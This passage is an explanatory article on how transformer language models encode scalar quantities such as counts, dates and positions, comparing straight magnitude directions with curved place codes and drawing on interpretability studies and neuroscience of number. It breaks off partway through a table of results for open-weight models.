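# Place codes and magnitude directions: two ways transformers represent scalar quantities

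## What it means for a transformer to represent a quantity

Place codes and magnitude directions are two ways for a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, to represent a scalar quantity in its internal activity. A scalar quantity has a single ordered value, such as a count, a position in a line of text, a year or an age. A magnitude direction stores the value as distance along a straight line. A place code uses overlapping detectors that each respond to a different part of the range, so the value becomes a position on a curve that bends through several dimensions.

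The same activations can contain both a curve and a usable straight direction, because a curve can rise steadily along one direction while bending in others. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku detects the approaching end of a line of text by rotating one curve into alignment with another. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) found that the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares two numbers along straight directions, although its representations of numbers also lie on a curve. Researchers therefore need to determine which structure each computation uses.

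### The working parts

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each, called the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-7B, this vector has 3,584 entries. Each layer reads from the vector and adds its result back, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one token to another, and the MLP, a feed-forward network, works on each token's vector separately.

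A direction is a vector u of length one. The projection of an activation x onto it is the dot product u·x, which measures how far x extends along u. The dot product of two vectors of length one is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Attention heads also use dot products to compare tokens. A head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix to get a query and each earlier token's vector by another to get a key, then scores each pair as query·key. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the head copies over a mixture of the other tokens' contents in those proportions. A head's ability to match a quantity at one token against a quantity at another therefore depends on how well the two vectors line up after its matrices have rotated and stretched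 them.

The model also normalizes the token's vector before each attention or MLP step, rescaling it to a standard length. Doubling the whole vector therefore changes almost nothing downstream. Normalization preserves the proportions among the vector's parts but mostly removes its overall length, which creates a difficulty for any code that relies on length.

Models appear to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions. The usual explanation is superposition. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) defines this as an activation being a sum of sparse features that far outnumber the dimensions and whose vectors are nearly perpendicular (the dot product of any two stays below some small δ). "Sparse" means that only a few features are active on any one token. Because the vectors are not exactly perpendicular, the features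 interfere with one another.

Researchers recover such features by training a sparse autoencoder. It encodes an activation x as a long list of non-negative feature activities, most of them zero, and rebuilds x by summing the active features' decoder vectors, each weighted by its feature's activity. A crosscoder does the same for several layers at once. A feature's tuning curve plots its average activity against the value of a quantity.

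A linear probe is a regression or classifier that researchers train to read a quantity off the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that quantity. Patching tests whether the model uses part of an activation by replacing that part with the corresponding part from another input and checking whether the output changes.

### Ten values in two codes

Take a quantity s that runs from 1 to 10. A magnitude direction stores it as

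v(s) = b + s·u

where b is a fixed offset and u a fixed direction. For the place code, take four features that peak at 1, 4, 7 and 10. Each has activity 1 at its peak and falls off evenly to 0 three steps away. Their decoder vectors d₁, d₄, d₇ and d₁₀ have length one and are perpendicular, and the activation is b plus the four decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activity.

| Value s | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
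|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance along u | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Feature peaking at 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature peaking at 4 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature peaking at 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Feature peaking at 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

With a magnitude direction, the activation moves by u when s goes from 4 to 5, and by the same vector when s goes from 1 to 2 or from 9 to 10. In the place code, when s goes from 4 to 5, the feature peaking at 4 drops from 1 to 2/3 and the feature peaking at 7 rises from 0 to 1/3, so the activation moves by (d₇ − d₄)/3. Between 7 and 8 it moves by (d₁₀ − d₇)/3, which points in a quite different direction. The path therefore turns a corner at each decoder vector. Rounder bumps would make the path a smooth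 curve.

Distances also differ between the two codes. On the straight line, 10 is twice as far from 4 as 7 is. In the place code, only nearby values share active features. Neither 7 nor 10 shares any with 4, so both are equally far from it.

Even so, this place code contains a magnitude direction. Multiplying each feature's activity by the value at which the feature peaks, then adding the products, gives s. For s = 5, the sum is 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 7 = 5. This works for all ten values, and the sum is, up to scale, a projection onto the fixed vector d₁ + 4d₄ + 7d₇ + 10d₁₀. A linear probe would therefore read s perfectly from either code.

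Features in real models are messier. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, computed tuning curves for bracket nesting depth, from 0 to 10, in Google's Gemma-2-2B. They call a feature selective if its peak is more than three times its mean, and monotonic if its tuning curve roughly only rises or only falls. Of the twenty features that varied most with depth in layer 14, fifteen were selective and four monotonic. In layer 8 they found a sharp detector for depth 0, a feature that increases with depth and a feature that peaks at the greatest depth. So a model can have both peaked and monotonic features for one quantity, though the labels can overlap, since a feature active only at the deepest level would meet both definitions. The average activations for depths 2 to 10 were also nearly identical in direction, unlike the even spacing in the toy example.

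### Adding, scaling and the trouble with values

Calling the magnitude direction "linear" and the place code "nonlinear" can mislead, because the word "linear" has caused confusion in interpretability research. Chris Olah revisited its meaning in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). An earlier definition from the same group held that a representation is linear if features correspond to directions. Olah pointed out that this mixes two claims, that each feature is one-dimensional and that features combine as vectors do in linear algebra. He argued that how features combine matters more.

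Olah's definition requires two properties. Composition as addition means that when two features are present together, the activation contains the sum of their vectors. Intensity as scaling means that when a feature is present more strongly, its vector is longer but points the same way. Neither property limits a feature to one dimension.

Representing a feature such as "this text is in French" takes one number, how strongly the feature is present, but representing a quantity takes two, its strength and its value. An on/off direction can't represent the value. If the length along a single direction through the origin represents both, the two can't be told apart. For example, if u is the vector for a value of 1 at full strength, then a 10 at half strength and a 5 at full strength are both 5u.

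In Olah's account, a multidimensional feature gives each value its own ray from the origin. Distance along the ray represents intensity, and changing the value changes the angle. Together, the rays form a surface that narrows to a point at zero intensity. Gurnee and colleagues apply this picture to character counts, treating the nearest point on the curve as the model's estimate and the vector's length as its confidence. Engels and colleagues found a similar shape in GPT-2, where days of the week and months of the year form circles. The main axis of variation in those features was an intensity direction that set the circle's radius, making the full shape closer to a cone.

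The offset b lets a magnitude direction meet the same requirement. If b marks that a quantity is present, halving the whole vector b + s·u halves both parts and leaves their ratio, s, unchanged. The values still lie on a straight line, but the feature now occupies a plane, and a change of value is again a change of angle. For some properties, the collision between value and strength of presence may hardly matter. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats size and sentiment as features whose strength is the magnitude along a direction, and with sentiment it is hard to say how "very positive" would differ from "positive, strongly present". The distinction is clearer for a character count, because a count of 42 is no less present than a count of 90.

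A curve can be described as one feature or as a row of separate, neighbouring features. Olah suspected that any multidimensional feature could also be written as a collection of one-dimensional ones, and proposed continuity as a sign that the single description is more natural. For example, if "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday, the space between the days has meaning. Engels and colleagues offer a formal test, which counts a feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Olah was not confident that any of these definitions would last. Successful probes and steering vectors are evidence that features add and scale, but they don't show how many dimensions a feature takes up.

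### Where the names come from

Place codes take their name from place cells. In 1971 John O'Keefe found nerve cells in the rat hippocampus that were each active only when the animal was at a certain spot in a room. He received a share of the 2014 Nobel Prize in medicine for the discovery (Nobel Assembly, 2014). Gurnee and colleagues compared these cells to features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to particular ranges of character count. Research on numbers already had a similar term. *A neural network model of mathematics anxiety* describes a "place-coding" model, built by Verguts, Fias and Stevens, in which units respond most strongly to particular numbers on a mental number line.

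Neuroscientists who study number have also debated the contrast between these two codes for two decades. Roggeman, Fias and Verguts (2015) review the evidence in *Basic Number Representation and Beyond*. Andreas Nieder and colleagues trained macaques to judge whether two displays of one to five dots held the same number, and recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex and the intraparietal sulcus. Many of these neurons responded most to one number and less to numbers further from it. The tuning curves were wider for larger numbers. Overlap between the curves explains why 8 and 9 are harder to tell apart than 2 and 9.

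Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found that many neurons in a neighbouring region instead fired more or less as the number of dots on a screen grew. They showed two monkeys arrays of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 dots while the animals waited to shift their gaze to a target on the other side of the screen. The number of dots predicted the size of the reward, but the monkeys did not need to use the number to do the task. Of 57 neurons, 14 fired more as the number grew and 17 fired less. Most of the number-sensitive cells preferred the smallest or the largest array, and few preferred one in between.

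Verguts and Fias's 2004 model puts the two kinds of neuron in sequence. Its input layer registers which locations hold an object, and its output units each stand for one number. No single location unit carries information about how many others are active, so the network needs a layer in between. Verguts and Fias trained only the output, and the activity of the middle units came to rise or fall steadily with the number of objects. On this account, the brain first sums the objects and then sorts the result into preferred numbers. Roitman and colleagues interpret their recordings this way. The Collège de France's *mathematical model of digital decision making* urges caution, because the two populations of neurons were recorded in different laboratories, animals and tasks.

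The populations are hard to tell apart. In *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?*, Chen and Verguts (2013) simulated neurons whose response only rises or only falls with number, added noise, and then sorted the neurons by the number that drew the largest response, as an experimenter would. Many seemed to prefer 2, 3 or 4, and their averaged responses looked like the tuning curves of number-selective neurons. Sorting a model's sparse features by their peaks could produce the same artefact, so researchers who do this should check for it.

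Chen and Verguts also note that units whose activity steadily rises or falls with quantity suit judgments of larger and smaller, while tuned units are more efficient for judging same and different. This fits the two language models, since Qwen has to pick the larger number and Haiku has to notice when a count has nearly reached a limit. But these are only two cases, and the analogy with brains has limits. In animals, representations of number get noisier as numbers grow. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026) found the reverse in three transformers, including Llama-3-8B. The spread of activations shrank for larger numbers, and shrank most along the magnitude direction. The spread also tracked how often each number appears in text, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.85, so it may be due more to the statistics of the training data than to anything like perception.

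## Magnitude directions: a quantity as distance along a line

In the simplest magnitude direction, v(s) = b + s·u, each step in the quantity moves the activation by the same amount. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, defined a version that keeps the order but drops the equal steps. Take three people with birth years 1850, 1900 and 1950, and let x₁₈₅₀, x₁₉₀₀ and x₁₉₅₀ be a model's activations for them. Birth year has a monotonic representation if there is a single vector u such that

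x₁₉₀₀ − x₁₈₅₀ = α·u and x₁₉₅₀ − x₁₈₅₀ = α′·u, with α′ > α > 0,

and the same holds for every other such triple. All the activations then lie on one straight line, in order of birth year. This amounts to writing v(s) = b + f(s)·u, where f can be any function that keeps rising across the range.

No set of real activations could strictly meet this definition, because two people with different birth years also differ in profession, nationality and the spelling of their names, and these differences affect their activations too. Heinzerling and Inui therefore tested the idea with artificial series of activations. They added different multiples of u to the activation for one person and checked whether the model's answers came out in order.

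Reports of a magnitude direction can differ in how much they claim. The weakest claim is that the projection onto u predicts the value, which a linear probe can show. A stronger claim is that moving an activation along u changes the model's output in order, for example from earlier years to later ones, which takes an intervention to show. The strongest claim is that nothing else in the activation carries the value, so removing the component along u would erase it.

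### Probes for places and dates

Much of the early evidence came from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They ran tens of thousands of names of places, historical figures, songs, films and books, along with news headlines, through Meta's Llama 2 models. They saved the residual stream at the last token of each name or headline and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude for places and dates for everything else. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. On examples held out from training, the probes for the largest model, Llama-2-70B, scored 0.911 for places around the world, 0.885 for release dates, 0.835 for the death years of historical figures and 0.746 for headlines. The lowest score was 0.359,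 for places within New York City. Small neural networks used as probes hardly did better than the linear ones.

A linear readout can therefore recover these dates, but as Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out, this does not establish the shape of the representation. Suppose a model had a separate yes-or-no feature for each country and no map. A probe could still predict a city's latitude by weighting each country's feature by that country's latitude, which would place every city at the centre of its country. The same kind of weighting recovered s from the place code in the ten-value example.

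To check for this, they trained probes with a whole country, century or decade left out and tested them on the missing block. They scored each prediction by the share of entities the probe placed closer to the right answer, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For Llama-2-70B, leaving out a country raised the average error on its places from 0.071 to 0.164, while leaving out a century raised the error on death years only from 0.115 to 0.119. The date probe was evidently using something that continues across centuries, though features that straddle the boundaries between centuries could also produce this result. Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured that the underlying structure is a mesh of reference points at several scales, with each place or date represented as a combination of the nearest ones, which is closer to a place code than to a line.

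Some of the probes' predictive power comes from the spelling of the names. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained decoders on only the two- to four-character sequences in each name. They reached an R² of 0.61 for places around the world, 0.60 for historical figures and 0.33 for New York City. The probe's score for New York is within the margin of error of the spelling score, so it is not evidence of a map of the city. The result for release dates is much stronger evidence, because spelling alone gave only 0.16.

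Gurnee and Tegmark also intervened on a single neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B that correlated at 0.77 with release dates. They gave the model prompts that named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", and held the neuron at a range of fixed values. This alone could change the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. The neuron does more than track dates, though. When they set it to zero on Wikipedia text, only two of the ten predictions that suffered most were digits of a year, and most of the others were words in titles.

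### Editing Karl Popper's birth year

Heinzerling and Inui did this kind of intervention systematically. They chose six numeric properties from Wikidata: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each property, they sampled 1,000 well-known people or places and asked several open-weight models questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They recorded each model's answer and its activation at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers. They then tried to predict the model's answer from the activation, whether or not the answer was correct.

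Heinzerling and Inui used partial least squares to find directions. This method finds directions along which activations vary together with a chosen target, whereas principal component analysis (PCA) finds those along which activations vary most, whatever the cause. Partial least squares returns a series of components, and a regression on the first k of them predicts the target from a k-dimensional subspace. In Llama 2 13B, whose activations have 5,120 entries, seven components predicted birth year with an R² of 0.91. Across the models and properties, two to six components were generally enough to reach 95% of the best score. When they shuffled the answers, the method found nothing predictive.

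A single component did much worse. For birth year in Llama 2 13B, the first component reached between 50% and 60% of the best R², and for latitude less than half. Heinzerling and Inui stress this limit, describing what they found as "low- but not one-dimensional subspaces", although one dimension is enough to represent a year. They add that edits along a single direction are therefore probably too simple.

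The regression predicts the value from a weighted sum of the components, so it still projects onto one combined direction, as any linear probe does. The number of components therefore doesn't directly count the dimensions that the value occupies. The extra components might be needed because the birth years lie along a bent path. They might also cancel out unrelated variation that the first component picked up, such as differences between professions that were common in different centuries. The regression results don't distinguish between these explanations.

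Heinzerling and Inui made each edit by adding a multiple of one component to the activations around the name, in five neighbouring layers. They used 80 steps covering the natural range along that component, and tested 100 held-out entities per property. They scored each series of edits by the rank correlation between the size of the edit and the model's answer, which is 1 if the answers are in perfect order.

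Without edits, Llama 2 13B correctly gave 1902 as Popper's birth year. Pushing the activation up along the first component changed the answer to 1929, then 1932, then 1941. Pushing it down gave 1887 and 1882, then 1619 over a long stretch, and then 1888. This series scored 0.91. The fifth component scored 0.98, so it changed the answer more smoothly than the first, even though the first was the most closely tied to the answer.

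Edits to population changed the answers less smoothly. For the German town of Zittau, a small edit raised the answer from 40,000 to 10 million, and larger ones held it at 1.3 billion and then at 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui point out that these are the populations of China and of the Earth, which appear often in text. They suggest that such frequent numbers, together with the way models split numerals into tokens, produce the jumps and plateaus. Steering along a straight line can also give unexpected outputs because the natural activations lie on a curve. Rank correlation measures only order, so the Zittau series also scored 0.98 despite this unevenness.

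The averages for Llama 2 13B show how far prediction and control can diverge:

| Property | Best R² | Components needed for it | Rank correlation of edits with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 7 | 0.84 |
| Population | 0.79 | 5 | 0.65 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 17 | 0.55 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 3 | 0.88 |

Elevation was by far the hardest property to predict, yet edits moved it more reliably than they moved birth year. Longitude was much easier to predict than elevation but the hardest to edit, perhaps partly because longitude wraps around at 180 degrees, so a straight line cannot keep all neighbouring longitudes next to each other.

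Edits also affected properties they weren't meant to change. Moving activations along the birth-year direction shifted the model's answers about death year, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Some of this is reasonable, since people born later tend to die later. But across all pairs of properties, the unintended effects averaged 0.58 in Llama 2 13B, compared with 0.85 for the intended ones. In Llama 2 7B the gap was smaller, with averages of 0.53 and 0.65. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may have a generic axis from small to large, which it turns into a year or a height depending on the question.

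These experiments support ordered control for at least some properties. They don't show that one line carries the whole value, because Heinzerling and Inui never removed a direction to check whether the value remained. The Popper example is evidence against a single line, since five of the six components they tried could change his birth year with a rank correlation of at least 0.72.

### Uneven spacing

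The definition of a monotonic representation does not specify the function f. For numbers, f is usually compressed, so the distance from 10 to 20 is larger than the distance from 110 to 120. If f is a logarithm, equal ratios correspond to equal distances, so 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced.

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, measured the spacing of numbers in six open-weight models. They had each model copy numbers, in prompts of the form "7=7, 95=95, 1004=1004, 12=", and took the activation at the last equals sign. The numbers came from groups clustered around successive powers of ten. They projected the activations onto a single axis, averaged the positions in each group, and fitted β, the factor by which the gap between neighbouring groups grows at each power of ten. β is 10 if position is proportional to the number, and 1 if position is logarithmic,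 since the gaps are then equal. For values in between, position grows as a power of s with exponent log₁₀ β, so a β of 2 means that it grows roughly as s^0.3.

They found the axis in two ways, with PCA and with partial least squares:

| Model | β with PCA | β with partial least squares |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
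| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.33 | 1.93 |

With PCA, every model came out close to logarithmic or even more compressed. In five of the six models, the numbers also fell in nearly perfect order along the axis, with rank correlations of 0.93 or more. Llama-3.1-8B's correlation was only 0.41, so its β means little.

Much of the compression disappears with partial least squares. AlQuabeh and colleagues explain that this method uses the numbers themselves as its target, so it favours an axis along which the activations are spaced like the numbers. But it can do that only if the activations vary along more than one axis. On a strict line b + f(s)·u, projecting onto any vector w gives w·b + f(s)(w·u), which is f with a different offset and scale, and β depends on neither. The difference between the methods therefore suggests that the activations spread or bend into further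 dimensions. Some of the difference may instead arise because AlQuabeh and colleagues report each method at the layer where it fits best, and these layers usually differ.

Length is another complication, because larger numbers often take more tokens. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues used random letter strings of matching lengths. In Llama-2-7B, a single axis captured 24% of the variation among these strings, compared with 60% among numbers. In Pythia and Mistral, however, the strings were still ordered with a rank correlation of 0.89, so part of the apparent number line in those models may reflect length.

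Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, avoided choosing an axis by measuring distances in the full activation space. The stimuli were 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, placed in simple sentences. At the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, differences between the logarithms of the numbers accounted for 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, while differences between the numbers themselves accounted for 14% to 32%. Logarithmic differences fit better in every layer tested in the second half of Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B. Digit structure also affected distance, but much less.

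Cacioli uses this to reconcile earlier papers that found logarithmic spacing with others that found linear encoding. A smooth compression is nearly straight over a short range, so a linear probe can recover values from it even though the overall spacing is logarithmic. Cacioli also cautions that distances alone don't show that a model stores a single number, because they would look similar for any smooth, steady compression, including a curve through many dimensions.

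The compression probably comes from how often different numbers occur in text. Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers in a sample of web pages and found that frequency falls off roughly as the number raised to the power −0.77. According to efficient coding theory in neuroscience, a system with limited capacity should give finer resolution to common values. For a distribution like this one, that means roughly logarithmic spacing. The link is only a correlation, since Cacioli didn't train models on text with a different mix of numbers.

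A model's activations may also contain a clear number line that the model doesn't compute with. Cacioli fitted a direction for the logarithm of a number and shifted activations along it while the model chose the larger of two quantities, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". In layer 5 of Llama, this moved the probability of the answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as shifts in random directions. In layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random directions. The difference between layers was much smaller in Mistral, where the effect was 2.9 times that of random directions in an early layer and 2.3 times in a late one. Later layers might also use magnitude in a way that a shift along one direction can't affect.

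### A line from local comparisons

A transformer can learn to represent order as position along a line without seeing any numbers. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) gave 10, 15 or 20 arbitrary tokens a hidden order and trained a one-layer transformer to predict which of two tokens comes first. Singh trained the model only on neighbours in the order, such as the third and fourth tokens, then tested it on all the other pairs.

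The model learned the training pairs almost immediately. It got distant pairs right only later, as its embeddings (the vectors it learns for each token) gathered along a single axis. With 15 tokens, position on that axis had a 0.96 correlation with true rank at peak performance. With further training, both this linear arrangement and the accuracy on distant pairs deteriorated. The model was also more confident about pairs that were further apart, as people and animals are in similar experiments.

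Singh explains the line by weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights. Suppose the model gives token i a score sᵢ = w·hᵢ, where hᵢ is its embedding and w is a fixed vector of length one, and puts the token with the lower score first. Getting the neighbours right with some margin γ requires

sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ ≥ γ for every i.

Among the embeddings that satisfy this, weight decay favours those with the smallest total squared length. Any part of hᵢ perpendicular to w adds length without changing the score, so weight decay shrinks it to zero, leaving hᵢ = sᵢ·w. The scores that minimise the total squared length are centred on zero, with gaps of exactly γ. For five tokens and a margin of 1, they are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The first and last tokens end up 4 apart even though the model never compared them in training, which is why it gets distant pairs right and is more confident about them.

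This solution meets Heinzerling and Inui's definition exactly. But the argument assumes that the model compares tokens by projecting them onto one direction. If a model compared tokens in some other way, the argument would give no reason to expect its embeddings to fall on a line. Singh found that the embeddings never became organized in runs without weight decay.

The trained models also departed from even spacing. Tokens at the two ends of the order sat further out, while those in the middle bunched together. Singh attributes this to the end tokens having only one neighbour. That can't be the whole explanation, because the end tokens in the simplified problem also have one neighbour, and its best solution is still evenly spaced. The difference probably comes from the actual training loss, which keeps decreasing as gaps widen instead of levelling off at a fixed margin. Widening a gap in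 the middle pushes half of the tokens further from zero, whereas widening the last gap pushes out only one, so the end gaps are easier to widen.

Singh then looked for similar lines in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, using the digits 0 to 9, the twelve months and size adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic". The digits' positions on the second principal component correlated with their rank at about 0.81; on the first, "0" sat far from the other digits. The size adjectives also fell into a clear order. The correlation for months was only 0.41, which could easily be chance with twelve items. Singh attributes this to months forming a cycle, in which December has to be close to both November and January. This agrees with the circles that Engels and colleagues found for months in GPT-2.

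The probe directions for the three domains were nearly perpendicular at every layer, with absolute cosines below 0.2. Qwen therefore seems to have a separate axis for each kind of order, whereas Heinzerling and Inui suspected a generic small-to-large axis in Llama 2 7B. All of these Qwen results are correlations from a handful of words, while Hindupur and colleagues used interventions to study number comparison.

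### Position as shrinking length

Recurrent networks, which update a single fixed-size state as they read, can instead use a vector's length to record an item's position in a sequence. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that store each item at a different order of magnitude, for instance at lengths of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, while the vector's direction identifies the item. The researchers call this an onion representation because any direction through the state cuts across several layers, so no single direction isolates one position. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea on a recurrent network trained to repeat English words sound by sound. The vector that each sound added to the state did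 shrink with position, but it also turned, until the same sound at distant positions gave nearly perpendicular vectors. When the researchers edited the state to swap one sound for another, edits that combined shrinking with rotation produced the intended made-up word 72% of the time, against 63% for the original onion scheme. For real words the figures were 93% and 90%. The advantage was concentrated from the fourth sound onwards, where shrinking alone left the positions too close together to tell apart.

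## Place codes: a quantity as position on a curve

In fixed-width texts, such as email archives and court rulings, each line breaks before it exceeds a maximum number of characters. To predict the next break, a language model needs a count of the characters already on the current line. This count isn't in its input, which consists of tokens that average about 4.5 characters but vary widely in length. Gurnee and colleagues used this task to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count, which they define as the number of characters since the last newline, including those in the current token.

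### Ten features for 150 counts

One prompt in the paper has lines of at most 50 characters. Its last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", is 42 characters long, so "aluminum" won't fit and the model should start a new line. On the word "called", two sparse features for character count were active, one that responded to counts of roughly 35 to 55 and another that responded to roughly 45 to 65.

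To find the rest of the feature family, Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from a body of prose, rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and averaged each feature's activity at every character count. Of the ten million features in their crosscoder, ten had smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with the count. Each rises and falls over its own stretch of the line, and the stretches overlap, so two features are active for most counts. The stretches get longer at higher counts, so the features divide the start of a line more finely than the end. In macaques, the tuning curves of neurons that respond to number also widen as the number increases.

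Crosscoders of different sizes learned features with very similar ranges, whereas a larger crosscoder might have learned ever narrower ones if the ten features merely reflected one way of dividing a continuous quantity. The ranges may be similar because the start of the line gives the first feature a fixed place to begin. Some features did split, but over the same range of counts. Three cover counts of about 20 to 45: one is active at all line widths, one is more active on wide lines, and one is more active near the end of the line. A feature's activity can therefore depend on line width as well as the count, which a tuning curve averaged over all widths hides.

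### From features to a curve

Gurnee and colleagues then studied the same quantity without using features. They averaged the residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with the same count, which gave 150 vectors, and ran PCA on them. Six components captured 95% of the variance. Capturing that much would take only one component if the averages lay on a straight line, and more than 140 if each count had its own perpendicular direction. The averages trace a curve resembling a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three.

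The ten features can reproduce this curve by interpolation. Between the peaks of two neighbouring features, i and i+1, those two do most of the work, so the activation is roughly

x ≈ b + fᵢ·dᵢ + fᵢ₊₁·dᵢ₊₁

where fᵢ and fᵢ₊₁ are the features' activities and dᵢ and dᵢ₊₁ their decoder vectors. In the earlier ten-value example, activities rose and fell at a constant rate, so the path from one decoder vector to the next was straight. In Haiku, they rise and fall more like sine waves. Suppose fᵢ = cos φ and fᵢ₊₁ = sin φ, with φ going from 0° to 90° as the count moves from one peak to the next. If the decoder vectors are perpendicular and have length one, the path is a quarter of a circle. Halfway along it, both activities are 0.71 and their weighted sum still has length one. On the straight path, both would be 0.5 and the length would dip to 0.71. Haiku's neighbouring decoder vectors are not perpendicular,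 so its arcs aren't exactly circular, but the path bends for the same reason.

Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone and averaged them by count. The resulting curve stayed close to the original, with slight kinks near the decoder vectors. Ten vectors can represent 150 counts because the relative strengths of neighbouring features indicate how far the count lies between their peaks.

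The feature list and the curve therefore describe the same object. The tuning curves give the ten feature activities at any point on the curve, and the sum of the decoder vectors, weighted by those activities, gives back the point, up to reconstruction error. This correspondence applies to averages, and individual tokens scatter around the curve.

The feature and curve descriptions are useful at different stages. Gurnee and colleagues first studied line-breaking with only probes and patching. They made little progress because they were probing for quantities that Haiku doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of token position and line width. They could use the crosscoder without guessing the quantity first, and its features helped them identify the right one. Once they knew what to average over, the curve gave a simpler account of the computation than dozens of interacting features did.

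### Removing the curve

To test whether Haiku uses this part of its activations, Gurnee and colleagues removed it at a single early layer by setting the activation's projection onto the leading components of the 150 averages to zero. They compared the effect on the loss with that of removing the same number of random dimensions. The loss is higher when the model gives the correct next token a lower probability. Removing the count subspace raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a newline. Substituting in the average activation from a different count also changed whether the model broke the line.

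Because of superposition, a six-dimensional subspace could hold parts of many unrelated features, in which case the effects of removing it would be weak evidence about counting. Gurnee and colleagues consider this less likely here because the character count is present on almost every token, which leaves little room for other features to share its dimensions. Removing the subspace mainly affects newlines, which supports their view.

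However, this ablation cannot show that the curvature matters. It removes every direction in the subspace, including any magnitude direction, so a model that read the count only along such a direction would also fail. The evidence that Haiku uses the curve's shape comes from the attention heads that compare the count with the line width.

### How attention heads bend the line

Haiku starts building the count from token lengths, which its embeddings already represent. In the first layer, several attention heads attend to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spread their attention over recent tokens. One head attends to the newline for about four tokens. A typical token has about four characters, so the head's attention to the newline indicates a low count, and its output pushes the estimate towards 16 characters. Once the newline is out of range, the head pushes the estimate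 higher, then corrects for whether the tokens in its range are longer or shorter than average.

Each of these heads adds vectors that lie almost along a single line, so none of them can produce the curve alone. But their outputs change at different counts, so the sum changes direction as the count grows, much as the path in the ten-value example turned when a new feature took over. Heads in the next layer refine this rough estimate. Gurnee and colleagues could predict the count with an R² of 0.93 from five heads in the first layer, and 0.97 from eleven heads in the first two.

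They also disrupted the newline prediction by inserting "@@", a delimiter in code diffs, into the aluminum prompt. Some of the heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to "@@", and the insertion drew their attention. They then tried 180 two-character insertions, most of which left a newline as the top prediction. The few that disrupted it were mostly code delimiters. Insertions that drew more of the heads' attention away from the previous newline tended to reduce the probability of predicting a newline more.

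### The count in open models

Haiku represents several other quantities on similar curves, including token length, line width, and the row and column numbers of tables. Sinii and Balagansky (2026) tested whether other models do the same in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*. They wrapped 1,000 web documents into 150-character lines and ran them through open-weight models. At each layer, they fitted a linear probe to predict the number of characters since the last newline. They then ran PCA on the average activations at the layer where the probe did best.

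| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components | Newlines predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% | 62.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% | – |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% | 63.9–75.1% (Gemma-3 family) |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% | 12.3–19.7% (GPT-2 family) |

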